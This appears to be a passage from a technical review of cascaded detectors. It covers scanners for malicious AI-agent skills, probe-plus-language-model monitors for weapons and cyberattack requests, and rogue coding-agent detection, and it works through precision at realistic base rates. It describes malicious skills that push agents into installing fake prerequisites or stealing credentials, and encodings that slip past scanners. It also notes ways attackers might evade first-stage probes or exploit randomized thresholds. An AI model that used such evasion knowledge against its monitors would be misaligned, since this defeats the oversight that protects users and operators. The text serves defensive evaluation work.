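| Snyk | February | ClawHub | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Repeated by Yang and colleagues | February | ClawHub | 1,184 | about 20% |
| Koc and colleagues | May 31 | ClawHub | 206 of 67,453 | 0.3% |

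Timing explains much of the difference. The highest figures come from a few weeks when attackers uploaded skills in bulk to a young registry. A single campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi reported. If 1,184 skills were 20% of the registry, the registry held about 5,900 in total. By early April, Hou and Yang's copy of the ClawHub archive held 49,592, and the same 1,184 skills would have made up 2.4% of it. Registries also remove malicious skills once someone reports them, which lowers later counts.

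Publishers upload skills to ClawHub, while skills.rest and skillsmp.com mainly index skills from public code repositories. An attacker targeting ClawHub users has to upload there, so a campaign may not appear in the other two registries.

The third reason is that the teams define "malicious" differently. Liu and colleagues required harmful behavior, such as stealing passwords, and signs that it was intentional. Pattern matching and a language model reduced the 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates. Of these, 762 did something suspicious in the sandbox, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. This count is a lower bound because it includes only skills flagged at every step. Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion after a later audit of rejected candidates.

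ClawHub, by contrast, uses a language model to review skills. The model labeled another 25,504 skills (38%) suspicious, but that label also covers benign skills with very broad permissions. Koc and colleagues warn against treating these labels as ground truth and decline to estimate prevalence from them.

Koi and Snyk published within days of each other about the same registry, but their reported shares of malicious skills differ by a factor of six. Timing can explain this only if the registry removed most of the skills Koi found in between. Snyk may have required more proof, since it confirmed all 76 of the malicious payloads it counted, while Hou and Yang cite Snyk's study for critical security issues in 13.4% of skills.

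A base rate between 0.16% and 2% seems more realistic than 12% or 20% for a scanner that checks a large registry in an ordinary month. A scanner that screens new uploads during a campaign may well face the higher figures. The base rate among installed skills may differ from both, because a few popular skills account for many installations.

### SkillSieve, layer by layer

SkillSieve's first layer runs pattern and code checks on a skill. The second uses four questions to check whether the skill's instructions fit its stated purpose, whether it conceals anything, whether it needs the permissions it requests, and whether its scripts match its description. SkillSieve also uses a jury of three models from different companies. If the models disagree, they read each other's evidence and vote again.

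| After layer | Malicious skills flagged (of 55) | Harmless skills flagged (of 335) | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: patterns and code checks | 55 | 106 | 100% | 31.6% | 34.2% |
| 2: four questions | 55 | 28 | 100% | 8.4% | 66.3% |
| 3: jury | 52 | 5 | 94.5% | 1.5% | 91.2% |

The second layer cleared 74% of the harmless skills that reached it, and the jury cleared 82% of the rest. About a third of the second layer's false alarms were cryptocurrency skills, which handle private keys for legitimate reasons.

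The jury's result depends partly on a policy for undecided cases. In four cases, two jurors still voted "safe" and one "malicious" after the second round. Hou and Yang treat such skills as malicious until a person has reviewed them. One of the four was malicious, so the policy caught one more positive but also produced three of the jury's five false alarms.

#### Precision at a registry's base rate

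The final precision of 91.2% applies to a set in which 14% of skills are malicious. With 52 of 55 malicious skills caught and 5 of 335 harmless ones flagged, the likelihood ratio is about 63. Precision would therefore be 39% at a base rate of 1% (95% interval 21% to 60%, by the log-odds method) and 9.2% at a base rate of 0.16% (4.1% to 19.5%). If the jury's majority had decided the four split cases, the estimate at a base rate of 1% would have been 61%, but it would rest on only two false alarms.

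Data in the same paper suggest that these figures are too pessimistic. The first layer flagged 31.6% of the harmless skills in the benchmark but only 13.9% of all 49,592 skills in the archive. Some of the flagged skills in the archive must be malicious, so the layer's FPR there is below 13.9%. The benchmark's harmless skills are evidently harder to classify than the archive's, at least for this layer.

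A rough correction combines the first layer's lower FPR on the archive with the later layers' measured performance, which leaves 5 of every 106 false alarms from the first layer. Precision is then about 61% at a base rate of 1% and 19% at 0.16%. The correction assumes that the later layers clear the same share of false alarms on the registry as on the benchmark, but they may clear more. In a trial on 52 packages for Feishu, an office platform, the first layer flagged 14 packages and the second cleared 13 of them, which is a higher share than on the benchmark but comes from a small sample.

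The archive scan also puts an upper limit on the base rate. If the first layer catches nearly all malicious skills, no more than 13.9% of the archive can be malicious. A base rate of 20% would mean about 9,900 malicious skills, and the first layer would have missed at least 3,000 of them.

#### How far to trust the recall

The first layer's threshold is 0.3, just below the lowest malicious score of 0.35. With no misses among 55 malicious skills, the lower limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for recall is 93.5%. That limit doesn't account for any tuning of the rules themselves on the same skills.

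The 55 skills are also probably not independent. Hou and Yang report that many skills in the benchmark share an author. They trained a classifier to replace the first layer, and its F1 on held-out skills fell from 0.918 to 0.671 when they kept each author's skills entirely in either the training or the test data. SkillSieve's hand-written rules may generalize better, but nobody has tested them this way. If the 55 skills came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 18 independent skills, and the lower limit on recall would drop to about 82%.

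Another test has the same weakness. SkillSieve detected all 100 disguised attacks, but Hou and Yang made them by applying each of five techniques 20 times, always to hide credential theft. In their example of one technique, encoding the malicious text, the attack scored 0.35 in the first layer, barely above the threshold.

The learned classifier remains as an optional shortcut that flags a skill outright if its score is at least 0.98. The shortcut reduces the number of skills that a language model must check by 32% and adds two false alarms. These lower precision only from 91% to 88% on the benchmark, but from 39% to 31% at a base rate of 1%.

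### SkillGate

SkillGate checks a skill when someone installs it. Its first stage searches the file for 530 patterns associated with attacks, and a file without any match passes. Otherwise, SkillGate extracts each match with up to 500 characters on either side and sends at most 20 of these excerpts to a language model. The model judges the excerpts but never receives the rest of the file.

| | Malicious files flagged (of 150) | Harmless files flagged (of 1,500) | Recall | FPR |
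|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 135 | 406 | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| Whole system, average of three runs | 115 | 17 | 76.9% | 1.13% |

In the test, 67% of files skipped the language model. If almost all files were harmless, about 73% would. A check took 0.8 seconds on average, and 2.2 seconds for files that needed the model.

The first stage misses 15 of the 150 malicious files, and the model then marks about 20 more as safe. Some of the missed attacks used unusual encodings or invisible characters. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know that SkillGate is in use, and they caution that recall on their hand-written attacks may not carry over to real campaigns.

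Yang and colleagues say their test set, in which 9.1% of files are malicious, imitates a real setting where most files are harmless. But 9.1% is 57 times the lowest registry estimate. The following table converts their result and those of SkillSieve and a pipeline built by Truong-Le and colleagues. That pipeline, which also runs each skill in a sandbox, caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones.

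| Scanner | Precision in its own test | At a base rate of 1% | At 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSieve | 91% | 39% (21% to 60%) | 9.2% (4.1% to 19.5%) |
| SkillGate | 87.5% | 41% (30% to 53%) | 9.8% (6.3% to 14.9%) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' pipeline | 93% | 9.3% (4.2% to 19%) | 1.6% (0.7% to 3.7%) |

The scanner with the highest published precision has the lowest precision at both registry base rates. Its published precision was high despite a false-positive rate of 8.3% because 57% of its test set was malicious. The test set had only 60 harmless skills, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 18.4%.

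SkillGate's interval is narrower than SkillSieve's because its test set has more than four times as many harmless items, but the interval doesn't account for variation between runs. In three runs on the same files, SkillGate raised 7, 24 and 20 false alarms. At a base rate of 1% and with the average recall, precision would be 62% based on the first run's false alarms and 33% based on the second's. The runs took place over three weeks, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the provider may have updated the language model in between.

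### Generated and real attacks

MalSkillBench shows how much a scanner's recall depends on who made the positives. Its 703 wild samples, malicious skills that attackers published, are very uniform. Two accounts published 569 of them (81%), and 86% persuade the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. A scanner that detects every skill from these two accounts would have 81% recall on the wild samples even if it missed all the others.

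The generated skills cover 108 combinations of delivery method, harmful behavior and hiding place. They include many attacks that work only through written instructions, which are almost absent from the wild samples. Scanners rank very differently on the two kinds of data:

| Scanner | Recall, all 3,944 | Recall, 703 wild | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) | Precision at a base rate of 1%, with overall / wild recall |
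|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 | 69% / 90% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 | 12% / 28% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 | 5.3% / 4.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 | 2.5% / 2.6% |

VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, detects 99% of the wild skills that deliver malware but only 9% of those that steal credentials. Guo and colleagues conclude that tests on wild samples alone are misleading. They are right about coverage, but the mix of attacks in their full benchmark is artificial because they aimed for roughly equal numbers in each of the 108 combinations. The wild samples are a better guide to the attacks of early 2026, while the generated samples are a better guide to what attackers could do next.

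The benchmark's equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills also affect the ranking. The full version of Sentry Skill Scanner has the highest F1, at 0.89 against VirusTotal's 0.36, but it flags 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills. At a base rate of 1%, its F1 would be 0.08 and VirusTotal's would be 0.33.

VirusTotal's count of four false alarms may be misleadingly low, though. In Koc and colleagues' data, it flagged 5,225 of the 67,453 skills on ClawHub, or 7.7%. If 1% of those skills were malicious, at most 13% of its flags could be correct, far below the 69% calculated from the benchmark. ClawHub's review classified only 150 of the flagged skills, or 2.9%, as malicious, and that review used VirusTotal's results as an input.

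The way Guo and colleagues chose their harmless skills probably explains part of the gap. They took popular skills that had passed ClawHub's screening, which draws on VirusTotal, so skills flagged by VirusTotal were less likely to be included. The benchmark may also have used a stricter rule for flagging than Koc and colleagues, who count even a "suspicious" result as a flag. The benchmark's harmless skills seem to have been much easier to classify than the registry's, at least for VirusTotal, whereas SkillSieve's were harder.

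Guo and colleagues chose popular skills to make the test demanding. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did the same with JavaScript packages. They argue that popular packages trigger more false alarms than random ones, which would make their measured precision a conservative estimate. But 47% of their test set is malicious. At a base rate of 1%, their measured precision would be conservative only if popular packages triggered false alarms at least 87 times as often as random ones.

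### The same scanner on different test sets

Four of the teams tested Cisco's Skill Scanner without a language model. They used different versions and different rules for what counts as a flag, which accounts for some of the spread in the results:

| Test set | What counts as a flag | Recall | FPR | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | static mode's verdict | 35.6% | 9.6% | 3.7 |
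| SkillGate | medium severity or higher | 47.3% | 17.4% | 2.7 |
| Malicious SkillBench, three sources | high or critical severity | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| The Devil Wears Markdown | any alert | 91% | 55% | 1.7 |

The FPR varies by a factor of 50, so no single value describes this scanner. Its likelihood ratio is below 4 in every test, so its precision is below 4% at a base rate of 1%.

Liu and colleagues compare the same scanner with their own pipeline, but at different base rates. They put the scanner's precision at 1.1% or less, which reflects the registries' base rate of 0.16%, and call their own 99.6% a 90-fold improvement. But the 99.6% comes from a test on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, and they drew the harmless ones from skills that matched none of their suspicious patterns. At a base rate of 0.16%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 28%. On the registries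 themselves, reviewers confirmed 21% of the skills that the automated steps had sent them, which is still a large improvement, at about 20 times the scanner's 1.1%.

Classifiers trained on labeled skills have a further problem, similar to the one Arp and colleagues found with app stores. Wang and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on the words or letter sequences in skills. When they split their merged collection at random, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless skills. When they tested on three sources excluded from the training data, the FPR rose to between 62% and 64%, while recall stayed near 95%. The best of the three flagged 340 of 545 harmless skills from the new sources. A single source supplied 293 of these false alarms, so the exact rate is a poor guide to performance on other sources. But the classifier had evidently learned to treat unfamiliar skills as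 malicious, and a test that contained only malicious skills from new sources would have shown its high recall without revealing the false positives.

When merging the collections, Wang and colleagues found 34 skills that one source labeled malicious and another harmless, and excluded them. They require stronger evidence of harmlessness than a clean result from a registry's scanner, so they also left MalSkillBench's 4,000 harmless skills out of their main set.

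## Controlled experiments on adding a cheap first stage

The skill scanners and their test sets differ in too many ways for the published results to isolate what a first stage contributes. A controlled experiment can isolate this by running the same items through the final classifier alone and through the cascade. Three research teams have done this with activation probes as the first stage and language models as the final classifier. Two further studies examined how a first stage behaves when the items it screens change.

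### Cutting the cost of a bioweapons monitor

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku costs about 25% as much as running Sonnet itself. To find a cheaper screen, they trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons, and tested them on about 6,500 other harmful prompts and several sets of harmless ones.

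Around 4,000 of the harmful test prompts are disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, so they carry less information than 4,000 independent attacks would. The other 2,500 are prompts that red-teamers had used to get a harmful answer from an earlier system. A classifier labeled the answers as harmful or not, so the set leaves out any attack whose harmful answer the classifier missed.

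Every cascade ended with the same classifier, a fine-tuned model as large as the one it guarded. As first stages, the team tried smaller language models, several probes, and a version of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained, which reuses all the computation of the earlier layers. The best first-stage probe scores every token and takes the highest value of a moving average, so that harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower the score of a short harmful passage. For each first stage, the team varied the escalation rate and averaged the cascade's recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

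The moving-average probe and the retrained layer did best. Each cut the compute used for monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer generally gave better results, but the probe did better when the whole cascade had to use less than 5% of the final classifier's compute.

The reason is that a fixed budget, here a percentage of the final classifier's cost, leaves each first stage a different amount of room to escalate harmless prompts:

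| First stage | Its own cost | Share it can escalate if the cascade may cost 10% | If the cascade may cost 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Smallest language model | 0.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| Second-smallest language model | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | 5.75% | 0.75% |
| Medium language model | 9% | 1% | none |
| Large language model | 25% | none | none |

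On its own, the retrained layer detects harmful prompts about as well as the large model in the last row. But with a 5% budget, it could escalate only 0.75% of harmless prompts, and many harmful prompts fall below a threshold that strict. The probe is a weaker classifier, but it can escalate over six times as many harmless prompts on the same budget.

The compute figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the true ones confidential. This matters little for the probe, which could still escalate 9% of harmless prompts within the 10% compute budget even if running it took 1%. The tenfold saving is less certain for the retrained layer, which uses a large part of the budget itself.

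The harmless test data includes OR-bench's borderline prompts, so on ordinary traffic the same threshold would probably escalate a smaller share of prompts and the cascade would use less compute than in the experiment.

#### Why the cascade sometimes did better than its final classifier

At some escalation rates, the cascade had slightly higher recall than the final classifier alone, even though a first stage can only remove alarms. This is possible because the team compared recall at the same false-positive rate. When the first stage removes false alarms, the final classifier's threshold can be lowered to catch more positives without exceeding that rate.

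Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. At an FPR of 0.1%, the final classifier alone catches 900 harmful prompts and flags 10 harmless ones. Adding a first stage removes 4 of the 900 harmful prompts and 6 of the 10 harmless ones, leaving 896 harmful and 4 harmless prompts flagged. The team can then lower the final threshold until the cascade flags 10 harmless prompts again. If that catches 25 more harmful prompts, recall at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 90% to 92.1%.

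The gain depends on uncorrelated errors, which is how Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain it, and on the first stage missing very few harmful prompts. An attacker can change how many it misses, and the team warns that the improvement may disappear if attackers find it easier to write prompts that reliably slip past the first stage. Nobody in this experiment tried to write such prompts. The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the new detectors, which ran on Claude 3 Sonnet models. Anthropic red-teamed a cascade with a probe as its first stage only later, for Constitutional Classifiers++.

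Even without attackers, the simple design can perform worse than its first stage alone when the first threshold is high, because it treats every discarded prompt as harmless.

### Sending uncertain conversations to a language model

For the second experiment, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect a different kind of positive, namely conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Most such conversations are legitimate, but a company might want to watch them more closely.

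They trained probes on synthetic conversations, using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model. Their test data came from six existing collections with a total of 6,461 texts. The smallest collection had 86 doctor–patient dialogues, and the largest had 2,984 chatbot conversations. GPT-4o labeled the texts, and they discarded those it rated as ambiguous or labeled with low confidence. They then balanced each collection so that half its texts were high-stakes.

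This cascade ranks all conversations by probe score, sends the ones closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averages the probe's and the language model's scores for those. The rest keep their probe score, so the first stage discards nothing. With a budget of 40%, for example, the language model scores every conversation between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read only this middle 40% did as well as the same model reading everything. Since the probe uses about a millionth of the compute of a language model, this cuts total compute by a factor of about 2.5. McKenzie and colleagues report that cascades matched the monitors that beat the probe on their own, using a half to a third of the compute. Even monitors that were worse than the probe improved the result when combined with it, which suggests that they made different errors. Only the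 most compute-intensive monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, gained nothing in peak performance from the probe, although a cascade came close to it with much less compute.

The rule of escalating the middle of the probe's ranking depends on the balanced test data. The probe is least sure about the middle when half the conversations are positive, but when one in 1,000 is positive, the middle is almost entirely ordinary conversations. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes and the probe places 95 of them in the top 30% of its ranking, the language model would read the middle 40,000 conversations, at most 5 of which would be high-stakes. An operator looking for rare positives would have to escalate the top of the ranking instead. The team found selecting from the top less consistent, but they tested it on data that was half positive. Their rule may work well on a service where high-stakes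 conversations are common, such as one where people ask for medical or financial advice.

McKenzie and colleagues' performance measure adds to the uncertainty. They compared cascades by the area under the whole ROC curve, averaged over the six collections, so the collection of 86 dialogues counts as much as the one of 2,984 conversations. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language model 55%. If 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, precision would be 30% for the probe and 36% for the language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should act alone where false alarms affect users, and recommend using probes as filters at FPRs of 20% to 40%. Such a filter passes on at least 20% of the texts that aren't high-stakes, so it reduces the second stage's computation by at most about a factor of five.

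### Two thresholds for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues also sent only uncertain cases to a language model, but they used the data to choose the two thresholds between which a prompt counts as uncertain.

To find the thresholds, their algorithm starts from a system in which the language model reads every prompt. It then hands prompts over to the probe from both ends of the ranking. Let $\ell_i^-$ be the loss if the probe calls prompt i harmless, $\ell_i^+$ the loss if the probe calls it an attack, and $\ell_i^{\text{LM}}$ the loss if the language model decides. The losses weight each kind of error with the 50:5:2 scheme that the team uses throughout. Handing over the k lowest-scoring or the k highest-scoring prompts changes the total loss by

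$$L(k) = \sum_{i\,\in\,k\text{ lowest}} \left(\ell_i^- - \ell_i^{\text{LM}}\right) \qquad\qquad R(k) = \sum_{i\,\in\,k\text{ highest}} \left(\ell_i^+ - \ell_i^{\text{LM}}\right)$$

Either sum can be negative. If the probe misses 10 attacks among its lowest-scoring prompts, but the language model would have missed 14 among the same prompts, letting the probe decide saves money and reduces errors. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than its own final classifier.

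The two ends don't affect each other, so the algorithm can repeatedly choose the end where the next group of prompts adds the least loss per language-model call saved. Continuing until the probe decides every prompt gives the lowest error for each budget. Some budgets require choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which an attacker could exploit by resending a prompt until it took the more lenient route. The point with the lowest error overall never requires a random choice.

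#### How much the cascade defers, and how much it gains

At its best operating point, the cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the cost calculation for Pro excluded its reasoning tokens.

Kramár and colleagues report that Flash decides 8% of prompts at this best point in their main comparison and error-bar calculation, but about 3% in the appendix that derives the thresholds. At 8% the cascade would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and at 3% about a thirty-third. They also mention a cascade that beats Flash at a fiftieth of its cost, which may be another point on the same curve. All these figures depend on a test set in which attacks are common. The share of prompts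 that fall between the thresholds could be quite different in a service with few attacks.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. Most points on the curve have overlapping 95% intervals, and the team advises caution in ranking them. A paired comparison would have been more precise, because the cascade and Flash alone can differ only on the prompts that the probe decides.

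The size of the test sets limits precision too. The team lists 33,132 short ordinary prompts but only 812 long ones, and gives no test counts for hard negatives. Those can be worked out from the published error rates. Every false-positive rate on harmless multi-turn conversations about security is a multiple of 1/61, which points to 61 conversations. The same method gives smaller numbers of attacks than the paper lists:

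| Test set | Prompts listed | Prompts implied by the error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Long ordinary prompts | 812 | 812 |
| Short hard negatives | not listed | 149 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | not listed | 61 |
| Short attacks | 918 | 431 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 320 | 259 |
| Long attacks | 1,718 | 231 |

For long attacks, the difference probably arose because the team removed prompts that matched its training data. (One probe, which they trained separately on long prompts, has rates that don't fit this pattern.)

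Flash wrongly flagged 12 of the 61 multi-turn hard negatives, and the selected probe flagged 7. The Wilson intervals are 12% to 31% and 6% to 22%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On the 812 long ordinary prompts, Flash raised 6 false alarms and the probe raised 10. The metric gives ordinary prompts its highest weight. If it weights the long and short groups equally, one false alarm on a long prompt counts as much as 41 on short ones, so a few long prompts can decide which system ranks first.

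#### Why averaging the two errors fails

To calculate error bars for the cascade, Kramár and colleagues approximate its error as a weighted average of the two classifiers' overall errors, where d is the share of prompts that the language model decides:

$$\text{cascade error} \approx (1-d) \times \text{probe's error} + d \times \text{language model's error}$$

With d at 8%, this gives 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%. A weighted average always lies between the two numbers it averages, so this formula rules out a cascade with a lower error than both its parts, which is the very result whose uncertainty the approximation is supposed to describe.

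The correct formula has the same shape but uses each classifier's error on the prompts it actually decides:

$$\text{cascade error} = (1-d) \times \text{probe's error on the prompts it keeps} + d \times \text{language model's error on deferred prompts}$$

These errors can be far from the overall ones, because the cascade defers prompts precisely when the probe finds them hard. Imagine 10,000 prompts on which the probe makes 264 errors and the language model 204, ignoring the weights. The 800 prompts between the thresholds contain 180 of the probe's errors, which leaves 84 among the prompts it keeps. The result then depends on how hard the language model finds those same 800 prompts:

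| Language model's errors on the 800 deferred prompts | Total errors of the cascade | True cascade error | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (10%) | 164 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 120 (15%) | 204 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 200 (25%) | 284 | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The cascade beats both classifiers in the first row and is worse than both in the last. The weighted average is the same in every row because it contains no information about the deferred prompts.

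The published curve comes from the cascade's decisions on real prompts, so the approximation affects only the error bars. They could be too wide, because the probe's uncertainty is weighted at 92% even though the language model corrects many of the probe's mistakes. They could also be too narrow, because they don't account for the small number of prompts used to estimate the language model's error on deferred cases.

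### When the share of positives changes

If a team measures its escalation rate on test data full of positives, its costs may be different in use. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *StepShield*. Their positives are "rogue" runs, in which an agent departs from its task to do something harmful, such as copying passwords to an outside server. Their cascade first checks each step the agent takes against 847 text patterns. If this check gives a high-confidence result, the system flags or clears the step at once. Otherwise, GPT-4.1-mini judges it.

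| Share of rogue runs | Steps sent to the language model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.1% | 25.8% |
| 15% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 26.9% |

A twentyfold increase in rogue runs raised the escalation rate by only 1.8 percentage points. All five figures lie on a straight line, as the formula for the escalation rate predicts. The line implies that about 25% of steps in harmless runs and 34% in rogue runs go to the language model.

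The cascade saves about three quarters of the language model's cost, but it is a bad detector. On 108 rogue and 108 harmless runs built from incidents that the developers had not used before, the language model alone had a recall of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. The cascade's recall was 75.9% and its FPR 44.4%. Both got worse because the patterns make final decisions, clearing some rogue steps and flagging some harmless ones that the language model never checks. At a rogue rate of 8.1%, precision is 60% for the language model alone and 13% for the cascade.

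The kind of harmless run affected the results far more than the share of rogue runs did. The patterns' FPR was 18.6% on a larger set whose harmless runs came from the templates the developers had used to write the patterns, but 77.8% on the new harmless runs. The language model's FPR fell from 36.4% on the larger set to 5.6% on the new runs. A team with only the larger set would have concluded that the patterns raise fewer false alarms than the language model. Felicia and colleagues measured the stable escalation rate on data built from those familiar templates, so it may not hold for new kinds of work.

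### When the negatives change

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a malware-scanning cascade in which a neural network called MalConv reads the raw bytes of each new program and sends suspicious ones to a sandbox. The training and test data comprised 184,103 Windows programs. Canale kept 3,634 harmless programs out of the training data. These were built with a different toolchain, the set of tools that turns source code into a finished program.

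At the same threshold, the network escalated 0.09% of harmless programs from familiar toolchains and 29.9% of those from the unseen one. If a company installed 3,000 new harmless programs a day, the sandbox would receive about 3 of them if they came from familiar toolchains and about 900 if they came from the unseen one. The network had apparently learned to recognize familiar toolchains and treated anything else as suspicious. A version that read whole files instead of the first two megabytes did no better, escalating 31%. A simpler model that used structural features of the files still caught 99.2% of malware at an FPR of 0.1%.

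The area under the ROC curve was a poor indicator of performance at low false-positive rates (FPRs). It was still high on the new toolchain, at 0.958, down from 0.999993. But 18% of the unfamiliar harmless programs scored above 0.999, so the network detected no malware at any FPR of 1% or less.

Canale then put the classifier into a simulated company network, with a stricter threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.1%, and let it raise alarms directly. These are the false alarms per day, averaged over three simulations:

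| New harmless programs a day | Familiar toolchains | Unseen toolchain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.6 | 57.3 |
| 3,000 | 5.3 | 539 |

Recall was 95% with familiar toolchains and 98% with the unseen one, so an evaluation that tracked only recall would have shown a slight improvement. The classifier's score added fewer false alarms when it was one of several signals and the system gave less weight to signals that fired often. In that setup, it added only about 4 to 6 false alarms a day on the unseen toolchain, but recall fell to 61% with 300 new programs a day and 49% with 3,000.

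Less abrupt changes can also raise the FPR at a fixed threshold. On another malware collection, Canale trained a model on three months of data and set its threshold for an FPR of 0.1%. In two of the later months the actual FPR was 0.35% and 0.62%, although the ROC area never fell below 0.9986. Canale recommends monitoring how often programs exceed the threshold, which requires no labels. An operator would notice a jump in the escalation rate from 0.1% to 30% within hours, but would still have to inspect some of the programs to learn whether a software update or an attack had caused it.

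### From fixed test data to precision in use

Running the same items with and without a first stage works well for comparing compute and ranking designs on those items. The results of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues and of McKenzie and colleagues are convincing evidence that a probe can do most of a language model's classification work on data like theirs. How much compute a probe saves on other data depends on the negatives, which make up nearly all of the traffic. StepShield shows that changing the negatives can even reverse the ranking of two detectors.

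These experiments cannot measure precision in use, because the experimenters chose both the base rate and the negatives. Canale's simulations show how much the base rate matters. In one of them, a company of 200 employees suffered about 49 attacks a day, and a cascade with the language model Gemini 4 as its last stage had a precision of 88%, with 3.3 false alarms a day. If a real company of that size suffered one attack a week and the cascade caught it with a single alarm, there would be 23 false alarms that week and precision would be about 4%. Canale acknowledges that false alarms would fill the analysts' day at a realistic attack rate.

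Converting the published rates to a lower base rate corrects only for the first choice. At one rogue run in 1,000, StepShield's language-model judge would have a precision of 1.7% with the FPR from the new templates and 0.3% with the FPR from the familiar ones, even if its recall stayed at 95.4%. Neither set of templates is a sample of what agents do in practice, so there is no reason to expect the true precision to lie between these two figures.

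## Red-teaming and live traffic

A cascade can be tested on live traffic, which contains real negatives in their real proportions, and by red-teamers, who change their approach after each failure. Anthropic's monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the best-documented cascade tested in both ways. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

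### Four versions of one monitor

The oldest version checks the user's message and the model's reply separately. The second is an exchange classifier, a single language model that reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. The third puts a smaller language model in front of an exchange classifier, and the fourth replaces that smaller model with an activation probe.

| Version | Model it guarded in red-teaming | Compute, relative to the oldest | Share of live traffic flagged |
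|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% compute figure is consistent with the escalation rates. In the cascade of two language models, the final classifier examined about 10% of traffic and used 23% of the compute, or 6.4 of the 27.8 percentage points. Examining 5.5% of traffic instead would take 3.5 points, and the probe adds almost nothing. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute that Claude Opus 4 needs.

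For escalated exchanges, the newest version adds two scores:

$$\text{final score} = 0.55 \times \text{probe score} + 0.45 \times \text{classifier score}$$

Both scores are logits, the logarithms of the odds that the exchange is harmful. With a threshold of zero, a probe score of +3 would outweigh a classifier score of −3, so the system can flag an exchange that the classifier alone would clear.

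The probe scores every token while the model is still writing, and one high score is enough to escalate the exchange. A long reply therefore has many chances to cause a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, 0.1% of 1,000-token replies would trigger one. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the score over 16 neighboring tokens during training (in use, a moving average does the same job). They also weight the training error at each position t by how harmful the averaged score z̄ makes the text look:

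$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t \times \text{error}_t \qquad\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

A confident false alarm in a harmless reply gets a large weight, so training penalizes it severely. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening gets almost no weight, so training doesn't push the probe to flag the opening because of what comes later.

### The offline test

Before deployment, Cunningham and colleagues tested several detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, none from red-teamers whose exchanges they had used for training. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They counted an attack as successful if a language-model grader judged the answer harmful and the detector never flagged it. A flag counted even if it came after harmful text had appeared, so the true success rates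 may be higher than reported.

The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost as few as a classifier built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked better than using either score alone or combining two language-model classifiers. A cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier could beat the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. The cascade saved less compute on live traffic, because escalating 5.5% of exchanges takes about an eighteenth of the compute needed to examine them all.

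Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight separately for each pair of detectors by minimizing the success rate on these same 7,000 exchanges, so the combined results look slightly too good. The bias is probably minor for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

They attribute the gain to the probe and the classifier using different evidence. When they compared how similarly pairs of detectors rank the same exchanges, the correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two language models. But all of these exchanges were attack attempts, so the correlation is evidence about whether the two detectors miss the same attacks, not about whether they raise the same false alarms, which affects precision far more. The lower attack success rate at a fixed WildChat flag rate is better evidence about shared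 false alarms, because a pair with many of them would have needed a stricter threshold and so would have missed more attacks.

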